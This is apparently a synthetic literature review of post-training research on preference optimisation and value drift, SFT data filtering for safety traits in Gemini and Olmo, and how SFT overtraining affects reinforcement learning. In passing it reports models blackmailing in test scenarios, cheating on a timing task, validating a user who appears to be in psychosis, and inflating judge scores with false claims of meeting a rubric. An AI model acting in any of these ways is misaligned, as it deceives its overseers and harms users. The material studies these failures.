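|---|---|---|---|---|
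| Abortion: support | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Abortion: neutral | 0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion: oppose | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration: support | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Immigration: neutral | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration: oppose | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action: support | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Climate action: neutral | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
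| Climate action: oppose | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from preference training as minimal, and report a similar pattern for HH. Their description fits the results on abortion, where SFT moved neutrality by 0.73 and no later method moved any stance by more than 0.13, but not those on climate action, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. SimPO also reversed nearly all of SFT's shift towards neutrality on climate action.

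Neutrality fell in all nine cases after SFT, so training on UltraFeedback seems to have made the model somewhat more willing to take sides. The side it took depended on the method. On climate action, PPO and SimPO increased support, while DPO mostly increased opposition. The supervised stage had the larger effect overall, but preference optimisation also had an effect beyond noise.

#### Little contrast in values

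The researchers attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets, which usually express much the same values. For each pair that resembled a test question, they measured the distance between the stances of the two responses. In both UltraFeedback and HH, most distances were close to zero. A typical pair differs in style or detail, so it provides little training signal to change the model's stance.

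This agrees with the formula Pan and colleagues derived for the best DPO model, in which training exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If half of each group takes a side, there is no difference to exaggerate. But the formula also implies that a small difference could matter. Suppose 52% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones take a side. At β = 0.1, the setting used here, DPO trained to its optimum would multiply the odds of taking a side by about 2.2, raising a 50% probability to 69%. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but a slight imbalance in UltraFeedback could still explain the drop in neutrality.

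### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a strong contrast in values. They collected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting response is always the chosen one, and in the other, the opposing response is.

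The next table shows how far the chosen stance gained ground in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. The last row averages all 11 topics.

| Topic | Support chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Opposition chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
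| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

DPO changed the model's stance substantially in both directions. After training on supportive responses, its answer about abortion changed from having no opinion to supporting access to safe and legal abortion, so SFT had not permanently fixed its stance. PPO had little effect, and SimPO's effect was between the two.

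These results also show that the stance labels can be ambiguous. For family values, the "opposing" responses defended traditional families, which a judge could reasonably label as support for "family and relationship values". When DPO used those responses as the chosen ones, it raised measured support by 0.18 and measured opposition by 0.20.

#### Two errors and a doubtful pattern

When discussing immigration, the researchers describe 0.46 as a change in support, but their full results list it as the rise in opposition and show that support fell by 0.06. They also write that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference model. In the standard loss, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, and the researchers describe the PPO penalty as working this way.

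They conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the supervised model already favours but moves the model only part of the way towards one it rarely takes. This holds for Qwen3-4B trained on WildChat, where the average gain was 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition, but not for Llama-3-3B, where opposition gained slightly more than support. On five of the 11 topics, Llama-3-3B's opposition rose by more than 0.5, so most of its answers on those topics must have ended up opposed.

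Their explanation for the pattern is also doubtful. They write that the DPO gradient is strongest when the supervised model already gives the preferred response a high probability, but DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, whatever the probabilities. The formula for the optimal model suggests a simpler explanation. If training multiplies the odds of two stances by the same factor, the one that started out rarer will usually still be less common afterwards.

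#### Why PPO moved less

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. They found that weakening the penalty allowed larger drifts, so it plays a part. But it can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has no reference model, and therefore no KL penalty, and it also hardly moved the model towards opposition.

The learning rate probably matters too. DPO used a rate of 0.00001, twenty times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO. These are recommended settings for each method, so the comparison reflects common practice, but it can't show that PPO would preserve a model's values if its updates were as large as DPO's.

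PPO also had a large effect on models after SFT on Alpaca. When opposition was the chosen stance, PPO raised it by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. One possible reason is that a model trained on Alpaca usually takes the supportive side, which gives PPO many responses to penalise, while a model trained on WildChat mostly hedges. However, the researchers report identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so these figures are evidence about only one model.

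#### Contrast or concentration

The synthetic dataset differs from UltraFeedback in topic as well as contrast, since all of its prompts concern the tested topics, whereas UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of pairs on other subjects. DPO may have moved stances so far partly because all the training was on those topics. To separate the two causes, one could train on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses. If stances still moved little, the lack of contrast would be the better explanation.

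This may not matter much to a developer, since ordinary preference data have neither property. A developer who wants preference training to change a model's position on a subject needs pairs about that subject in which the chosen and rejected responses disagree.

### Olmo became less cautious during DPO

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found large changes in values during ordinary preference training of another open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. The study followed the model through its whole training, which was SFT on reasoning, then SFT on instructions, then DPO, and finally RLVR.

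The study uses about 44,000 queries, each of which implicitly sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. The values range from "trauma responsiveness" to "luxury". A language model scores how strongly a response favours each of the two values, and the one with the higher score wins. A Bradley-Terry model then ranks all the values by their wins and losses.

The ranking changed most during the instruction SFT and DPO, less during the reasoning SFT, and least during RLVR. The researchers suggest that RLVR had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check and included no further training on preferences.

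Values connected with safety rose during SFT, which included examples meant to teach safe behaviour. They fell again during DPO, even though the Allen Institute had curated the preference data. In one case, the model learned during DPO to validate the beliefs of a user who appeared to be in psychosis.

A summary from MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, attributes most of the change during DPO to the model refusing less often. For many of the safety-related values, the response that expresses the value most strongly is a refusal to help, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of these. DPO may therefore be better described as weakening the model's tendency to refuse than as rearranging 265 values.

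The effect was also largely predictable. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), from the same project, compared the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected responses and measured how well the difference lined up with each value. Without any training, this predicted the order of the changes with a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 is perfect, which suggests that the preference data was not neutral with respect to values.

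The Olmo and *Value Drifts* results can be reconciled, because preference training can leave a model's politics roughly where SFT put them and still make it less cautious. In most UltraFeedback pairs, the two responses took similar stances on political topics, while the responses in Olmo's preference pairs evidently differed in willingness to help. The drop in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback could even be a mild form of the same loss of caution, since GPT-4o would label a refusal to answer as neutral.

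### Gemini with and without its later training

Both of those studies used fairly small models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* made a similar comparison using two of the company's commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers applied SFT with the Gemini mixture to the pretrained versions of both models. They compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

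The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- **Dilemmas:** Single prompts adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool, presented the model with an alignment dilemma. A second model judged how often it made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware of being tested.
- **Refusals:** One set of prompts looked harmful but was benign, and another was actually harmful. The first measured needless refusals and the second unsafe answers.
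- **Cheating:** The model had to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it couldn't edit. The researchers counted how often it cheated in some way.
- **Ordinary use:** Automatic raters looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, though many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

Google DeepMind's researchers also ran ODCV, a published safety benchmark. They describe the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" across the evaluations. They hadn't expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related properties. They warn against assuming that the result applies to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

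The comparison shows that the later stages changed little in these tests, but different training might have changed more. Google's reinforcement learning may have had other aims, or its effects on safety may have been weak. One reader of the post suggested that Google might just be bad at this kind of training. In *Value Drifts*, the same supervised model changed little when trained on one preference dataset and a lot when trained on another. A test of how much later training could change Gemini would have to use training that targets the behaviour in question.

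Readers also asked how much of the result was due to SFT rather than pretraining, which the comparison doesn't separate, and what exactly Google counts as SFT. The definition matters because a supervised dataset can contain responses from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Training on those responses would then pass on behaviour the other model learned through reinforcement learning.

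### Why filtering the supervised data often fails

If SFT is responsible for an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show it and delete them. In a follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the researchers report that this works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits that appear in Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

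- **Negative emotion:** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise 800 documents with dates in that year.
- **Blackmail:** The model resorts to blackmail in a scenario that the researchers themselves call highly contrived.

Olmo 3 doesn't share these traits after its own SFT, so the researchers used its data for comparison. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT mixture and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them in several runs, changing only the responses. One run used Olmo's original responses, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In each of the others, a single teacher model answered every prompt. The teachers were Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

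The trained model still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely stopped doing both when trained on Olmo's original responses. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the responses. The results with Kimi and GLM also tended to follow the teacher, so the effect wasn't peculiar to Olmo's data.

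Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's supervised prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because after SFT on the same data, Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's.

#### Replacing responses and dropping prompts

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible for the date confusion. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts (about 7%), at least one of the two available responses mentioned a date. The table shows how treating these prompts differently from the rest affected date confusion.

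| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Olmo data | Appears |
| Olmo data | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Disappears |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Remains |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo data | Stays low |

Replacing the responses to this small group of prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts (about 5%) where at least one response involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that the training passes on this tendency.

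This makes sense because SFT works only by imitation. Deleting a response in which the assistant doubts the date removes one example of doubt, but it doesn't teach the model to accept the date. When given a document from 2026, the model still generalises from the examples that remain. A replacement response adds an example of accepting the date.

Blackmail was harder to trace than date confusion because almost every group of prompts the researchers tried affected it. One group contained just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, taken from a safety dataset and making up less than 1% of the data. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest still increased blackmail.

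#### Which explanations survive

The researchers began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For blackmail and date confusion, the experiments count strongly against two kinds of explanation. Pretraining can't have locked these traits in, because SFT with different responses removed them. The choice of prompts can't be the main cause either, because the traits appeared and disappeared while the prompts stayed the same.

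These results are also evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Subliminal learning is known to occur between models that started from the same initial parameters, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. A simple transfer of traits also would not easily explain why the trained models doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

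The three traits don't rise and fall together. This is evidence against another explanation, that the data lead the model to identify as Gemini and therefore to adopt everything it learned about Gemini in pretraining.

Two explanations remain. The undeleted responses may contain milder forms of the trait that an automatic filter misses. Or the model may infer from the data as a whole what sort of assistant it should be, and fill in the missing behaviour to match. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They take this as mild evidence for the second explanation, but many mild examples spread across the data would produce the same rise.

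The blackmail results are the weaker of the two sets because they were noisier and because, after SFT, Olmo almost never identified blackmail as an option in its reasoning. Its low blackmail rate therefore probably reflects a lack of ability rather than better values. Gemini trained on Olmo's data is a better test. It identified the option only slightly less often than Gemini trained on other teachers' data, and it was the least likely to use blackmail when it did.

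#### When filtering does work

Removing data can change a model's safety. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole dataset, despite the smaller number of examples. DPO on the less safe half of HH's helpful part also made it less safe than DPO on all of that part. These filters removed half the data and so changed its overall character, whereas dropping 5% to 7% of the prompts leaves the rest of the teacher's style in place.

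Adding good examples looks more dependable. In the next post in Google DeepMind's series, *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, researchers first trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits they wanted it to have, then fine-tuned it on synthetic chats that demonstrated them. The chats effectively instilled the traits, and the model showed them even in situations unlike the training examples.

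For a mixture that includes HH, this suggests rewriting the many harmful chosen replies in HH's harmless part instead of only deleting them. Deleting them removes some bad examples but also much of the model's practice with hostile requests. Careful new answers to the same prompts would keep that practice and show the model how to respond. They would also carry over some habits of the model that wrote them, so the developer should first test that model for unwanted traits.

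## When more supervised training leaves less for reinforcement learning to gain

In mathematics, a model that scores higher after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can end up behind a lower-scoring one after reinforcement learning. This may happen when the higher-scoring model has trained too long on the same solutions and gains little from reinforcement learning. Choosing the SFT model with the best score as the starting point for reinforcement learning can therefore be a mistake.

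Most of the evidence comes from mathematics with RLVR, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. Some of it should also apply to preference training on dialogue, because SFT can narrow a model's range of answers in any subject. If a developer samples preference pairs from that model after SFT, the two responses may be nearly identical. But a reward model gives graded scores, so two different answers rarely tie, and DPO can train on responses that other models wrote. Preference training is therefore less likely than RLVR to run out of signal.

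### A high score can be a poor guide

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, varying the number and kind of solutions and the number of passes. They then applied RLVR to the supervised models and compared pass@1, the average share of correct answers, before and after RLVR on seven mathematics benchmarks.

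For Llama, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR, a correlation of about 0.66. The SFT score therefore helps predict the RLVR score, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Repeated passes over the same data were one cause of the mismatch between scores before and after RLVR. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for four passes, but its score after RLVR stopped improving after two. With Qwen3, SFT raised the score well above the base model's but lowered the score after RLVR. For the same amount of computing, though, two passes over half of the solutions usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RLVR.

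Training on short solutions also gave misleading scores. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly, and its score rose faster during supervised training than with randomly chosen solutions. After RLVR, however, the models trained on short solutions scored clearly lower than those trained on randomly chosen ones. One likely reason is that short solutions contain little of the checking and backtracking that hard problems need. Some popular data selection methods favour these easy, natural-looking examples.

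#### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues found that two other measurements predicted the final score better. One is held-out loss, the ordinary SFT loss on solutions the model hasn't trained on. After many passes, a model may get more final answers right while giving less and less probability to any correct solution that differs from its own. Held-out loss measures this drop in probability, and pass@1 doesn't. If the model gives a probability of 0.1% to a token in such a solution, that token adds 6.9 to the loss.

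The other is pass@k at a large k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Kang and colleagues used $n = 256$ and $k = 64$.

Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while a second solves half of the problems 98% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@64 is almost 100% for the first model and about 86% for the second. RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the model writes, so the first model has more to gain.

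The table shows how well each measurement ranked the supervised models by their eventual score, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of solutions and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not used | 0.94 |
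| Choice of solutions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not used | 0.98 |

Even pass@1 ranks the models fairly well, so it is still useful for ruling out the clearly bad ones, but it is least reliable for choosing among the best. Kang and colleagues didn't test DPO, and they left Qwen3 out of this analysis because its final scores hardly differed.

### How the training signal disappears

Kang and colleagues used GRPO, the most common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, so it depends on the answers in a group getting different scores.

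SFT can remove those differences. The loss on a token reaches zero only when the model gives that token a probability of 1, so each further pass pushes the probabilities of the same tokens closer to 1. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes. The training loss was 0.111 after 2 passes and 0.002 after 32. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the model trained for 32 passes would reproduce a typical 500-token training solution word for word about 37% of the time, while the model trained for 2 passes would practically never do so. Entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens, fell from 0.184 after 2 passes to 0.024 after 32.

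A model this certain writes much the same answer each time, so its answers to a given prompt tend to be all correct or all wrong. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, with a reward of 1, and six are wrong, with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the model learns to prefer the correct ones. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the gradient for that prompt is zero.

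Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, and a group of $g$ independent answers,

$$P(\text{no signal})=(1-p)^g+p^g,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance of the rewards}]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | Groups of eight with no signal | Expected variance |
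|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.219 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.164 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.079 |
| 8.3% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.017 |

A prompt the model solves 98% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 2% of the time. Although both models in the earlier example have the same pass@1, the even one would learn from almost every group and the uneven one from only about one in seven.

Larger groups help only a little. With 16 answers instead of eight, a prompt with a 2% success rate still gives no signal 72% of the time. The GRPO variant DAPO instead discards groups without a signal and samples more prompts. This keeps the batches useful, but the model still learns nothing from the prompts it always fails.

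#### What the explanation leaves out

Aphale and Liu tested their account on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes and then ran GRPO for 400 steps, three times for each length. More SFT raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the best pass@10 during GRPO was 80.6% for the model with the least SFT and 48.1% for the one with the most. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 35% to 41% of problems before GRPO, but all four of its versions improved slightly and kept their ranking.

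Those figures overstate the reversal in Qwen. In a separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% with the least SFT and 55.3% with the most. The best result was 64.3%, after 1.9 passes of SFT. GRPO lowered pass@10 for every Qwen version, even those with light SFT.

A vanishing gradient also cannot explain how the decline began. If the success rate were 18.7% on every problem, only 19% of groups would lack a signal. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the most heavily supervised model then fell to a success rate of 2% by step 200. A missing gradient alone would have left the model unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that momentum and weight decay, two parts of the optimiser that act even without a fresh gradient, degraded the model further, but something else must have started the decline.

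Liu and colleagues found that gradients during reinforcement learning were much larger in the model with 32 passes of SFT than in the one with 2, the opposite of what the simple account predicts. Yet the 32-pass model's weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues infer that long SFT had left it in a region where small changes to the weights have large effects. Large gradients that keep changing direction would produce this pattern, because the steps would partly cancel. Loss of variety is probably part of the problem, but a model can also have large gradients and still fail to learn from them.

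### Why more supervised data can raise the final score

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat the final ceiling as the score after SFT plus "plasticity", the most that reinforcement learning could still add. They estimated the ceiling by starting reinforcement learning from many points in SFT, fitting an S-shaped curve to each run and calculating where the curve would level off.

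Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 889,000 mathematics solutions, had an estimated ceiling of 81.1 when it switched to reinforcement learning early and 85.7 when it switched after 15 times as much SFT. The model learned far faster from a set of 1,000 solutions, but its supervised score soon stopped rising. The small set left room for an average gain of 3.7 points from reinforcement learning, compared with 9.4 for the large one.

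The Qwen ceilings are extrapolations that no model reached. For Llama 3.2 3B, Ding and colleagues instead report the best scores they measured, with reinforcement learning limited to 200 steps.

| Supervised solutions | Best score with SFT alone | Best score after reinforcement learning | Lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 0.70 |
| 102,000, easy | 52.0 | 53.7 | 0.59 |
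| 102,000, mixed | 53.2 | 55.1 | 0.54 |
| 102,000, hard | 55.3 | 56.3 | 0.50 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning added at most 3 points, so nearly all of the difference between these models came from SFT. The model with the most supervised data also gained the most from reinforcement learning. Without any SFT, the score stayed at about 2 during reinforcement learning. In this case, a weak supervised stage did limit the final model, at least over 200 steps.

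#### More solutions or more passes

The two findings are compatible because "more SFT" can mean training on more distinct solutions or making more passes over the same ones. New solutions train the model on other ways to solve problems, while repeated passes eventually only raise the probability it assigns to wording already in the training data.

Ding and colleagues' own results show both effects. They divide SFT into phases by how far held-out loss is from its minimum. Training is stable while the loss is within 2% of the minimum. After the minimum, they call a rise of 2% to 10% mild overfitting and a larger rise severe. For the largest set and the hard set, the estimated ceiling was highest in the stable phase. For the small and easy sets, it was often highest under mild overfitting, because the supervised score was still improving. Continuing to train on the easy set into severe overfitting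 made the ceiling fall quickly.

This fits what Kang and colleagues found with repeated passes. Their models trained for a single pass had probably stopped too early, and those trained for up to eight had gone too far. Both groups also found that training on easy examples, whether selected by length or by difficulty, prepared a model less well for reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues disagree about whether held-out loss can be used to choose between datasets. Kang and colleagues say it can't, because each of their datasets had its own held-out examples and some examples are harder to predict than others. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model on the same 199 solutions. Datasets with a lower minimum loss had higher final scores, with a correlation of −0.98 across the five datasets in the table. But the 199 solutions came from the same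 pool as the larger datasets, which gives the larger datasets an advantage over the set of 1,000 examples from elsewhere.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3 on more solutions greatly improved its score after supervised fine-tuning but not its score after RLVR. A likely explanation is that the base model had already learned this kind of reasoning in pretraining, whereas Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 2.3 points, had nearly everything to learn from the solutions.

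A fixed number of passes is therefore a poor rule for when to switch to reinforcement learning. When training a model to find security flaws, Li and colleagues got worse results from reinforcement learning after 5 supervised passes than after 3, which they attributed to reduced exploration. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) reports the best results after 8 and 10 passes, when entropy was moderate. After 4 passes the model was still very uncertain, and after 12 or 14 its entropy collapsed towards zero during generation. A better approach is to add distinct solutions while they help, stop supervised training when held-out loss flattens, and try reinforcement learning from a few checkpoints around that point.

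### Ways to keep or restore variety

#### Screening by entropy

Aphale and Liu propose measuring entropy before reinforcement learning and treating low-entropy checkpoints as risky. The test takes little compute because it uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, averaged over 40 prompts. Across the Qwen runs, checkpoints with higher entropy tended to reach a higher peak pass@10 (rank correlation 0.69).

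Their cut-off of 0.18 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) is less convincing. In the run they used to set it, the screen flagged the checkpoint at 1.9 passes, which did best in the larger evaluation, and let through the one at 3.8 passes, which came fourth of five. They add a second check that flags a run during training if its entropy halves between steps 10 and 150. Stopping such a run at step 150 would save 62.5% of its compute. Pass@64, which Kang and colleagues found to be the best predictor, would have helped little here because it was almost the same for every checkpoint.

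Raising entropy alone doesn't fix a model either. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains a model to spread a little probability evenly over all tokens. With it, the most heavily supervised Qwen model had the highest pass@1 of any version before GRPO (60%) but the lowest peak pass@10 during GRPO (21.4%). Variety helps only if it includes plausible alternative answers, and most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense in any given position.

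#### Moving back towards the base model

Liu and colleagues try to repair a model after too much SFT. In their method, Rejuvenation, they first average the weights of the over-trained model with those of the base model. They then look for the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfident predictions and reset them to their base-model values.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
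|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model with 32 supervised passes scored 0.9 points higher than the model with 2, but afterwards it scored 2.1 points lower. Rejuvenation nearly halved the over-trained model's score but still gave the best final result.

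Averaging the weights accounts for most of the benefit, since it raised the final score to 17.0 without resetting any neurons. Stopping SFT after 2 passes gives the same score, so the method is mainly useful to someone who has only the over-trained model and its base. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 2-pass model, the final average rose from 17.0 to 17.6, but the model got worse at mathematics.

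Long SFT did less damage in a test of Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent using software tools. The over-trained version finished with 70.3 on retail tasks, against 78.3 for the moderately trained one, but did better on airline tasks, with 19.9 against 16.1. Rejuvenation scored 77.0 on retail in Liu and colleagues' table, slightly below moderate training, although they write that it matched or beat moderate training on both sets of tasks.

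#### Proximal SFT

It is also possible to change SFT itself so that the model becomes certain more slowly. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a device from the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. They compare the model with a recent copy of itself and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

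$y_t$ is the next token of the example solution, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the recent copy. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the token has become since the copy was made. With ε at 0.28, the objective stops raising the probability of a token that began at 10% once it reaches 12.8%. A new copy replaces the old one every few steps, and the probability can then rise again.

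Right after each replacement, the ratio is 1 and the update is the same as in ordinary SFT. The method therefore limits how fast any one token's probability can rise, but not how high it can eventually go. When Zhu and colleagues never replaced the copy, the model learned little, scoring 13.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 11.3 before training and 19.4 for the standard version.

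On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal SFT averaged lower than ordinary SFT in mathematics before reinforcement learning (47.0 against 48.0) and higher after it (53.3 against 52.4). The order also reversed for Llama 3.1 8B. These differences are small, and the larger benefit was outside mathematics. Ordinary SFT on mathematics cut Qwen's instruction-following score from 73.9 to 54.4, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. With proximal SFT, the score stayed at about 73 throughout.

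### What happens in conversation

In another test, much closer to preferences in dialogue, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, using either ordinary or proximal SFT, and then applied DPO. One version used twice as many proximal SFT steps. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and Arena-Hard scores.

| Supervised stage | AlpacaEval 2 before DPO | After DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | After DPO |
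|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 12.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| Proximal SFT, doubled | 12.0 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 30.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 11.8 | 23.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 |

The ranking reversed completely on both benchmarks. Doubling proximal SFT raised the Arena-Hard score by 6 points before DPO but lowered it by about the same amount after DPO. DPO doesn't use groups of sampled answers, so the signal can't have disappeared the way it does with GRPO. But as with Archangel, both stages used the same chosen responses, so the model may have had less left to learn from DPO. These results come from one small base model and one dataset. Longer SFT did help DPO in Li and colleagues' security task, where the model lacked the skill the task required.

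The same effect can appear in reinforcement learning on conversations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used health conversations in which a language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The starting models were already assistants, and some received extra SFT before reinforcement learning, on answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, longer SFT led to lower scores after reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for Qwen2.5-3B.

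Llama finished at 0.526 with the extra SFT and 0.602 without it, while both Qwen models finished slightly higher with it. All three did best when on-policy distillation replaced SFT. That method trains on the larger model's probabilities for each token, so the smaller model learns several reasonable continuations instead of one. Entropy also stayed higher, although Wang and colleagues caution that this alone doesn't explain the better results.

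Graded rewards bring a different danger, that a model will learn to raise its score by telling the judge its answers are good. On science questions, the Qwen model with SFT appeared to gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, but much of the gain came from such claims. One response included statements that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, but not the derivation that the question asked for. A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's responses, compared with 1.7% after distillation. When the judge ignored these claims, the score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The larger model had written the training answers to satisfy a rubric, so SFT may well have introduced such claims, which reinforcement learning then rewarded.

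### A theorem about the two stages

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that each stage undoes some of the other's work. Their theorem for SFT followed by reinforcement learning assumes that the supervised model matches the distribution of its training responses exactly, that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the best possible model under a KL penalty. The SFT loss then changes by

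$$C(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]\ \ge\ 0$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalising sum from the formula for the best model. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so $C(\beta)$ can't be negative. It is zero only if all the responses to each prompt earn the same reward.

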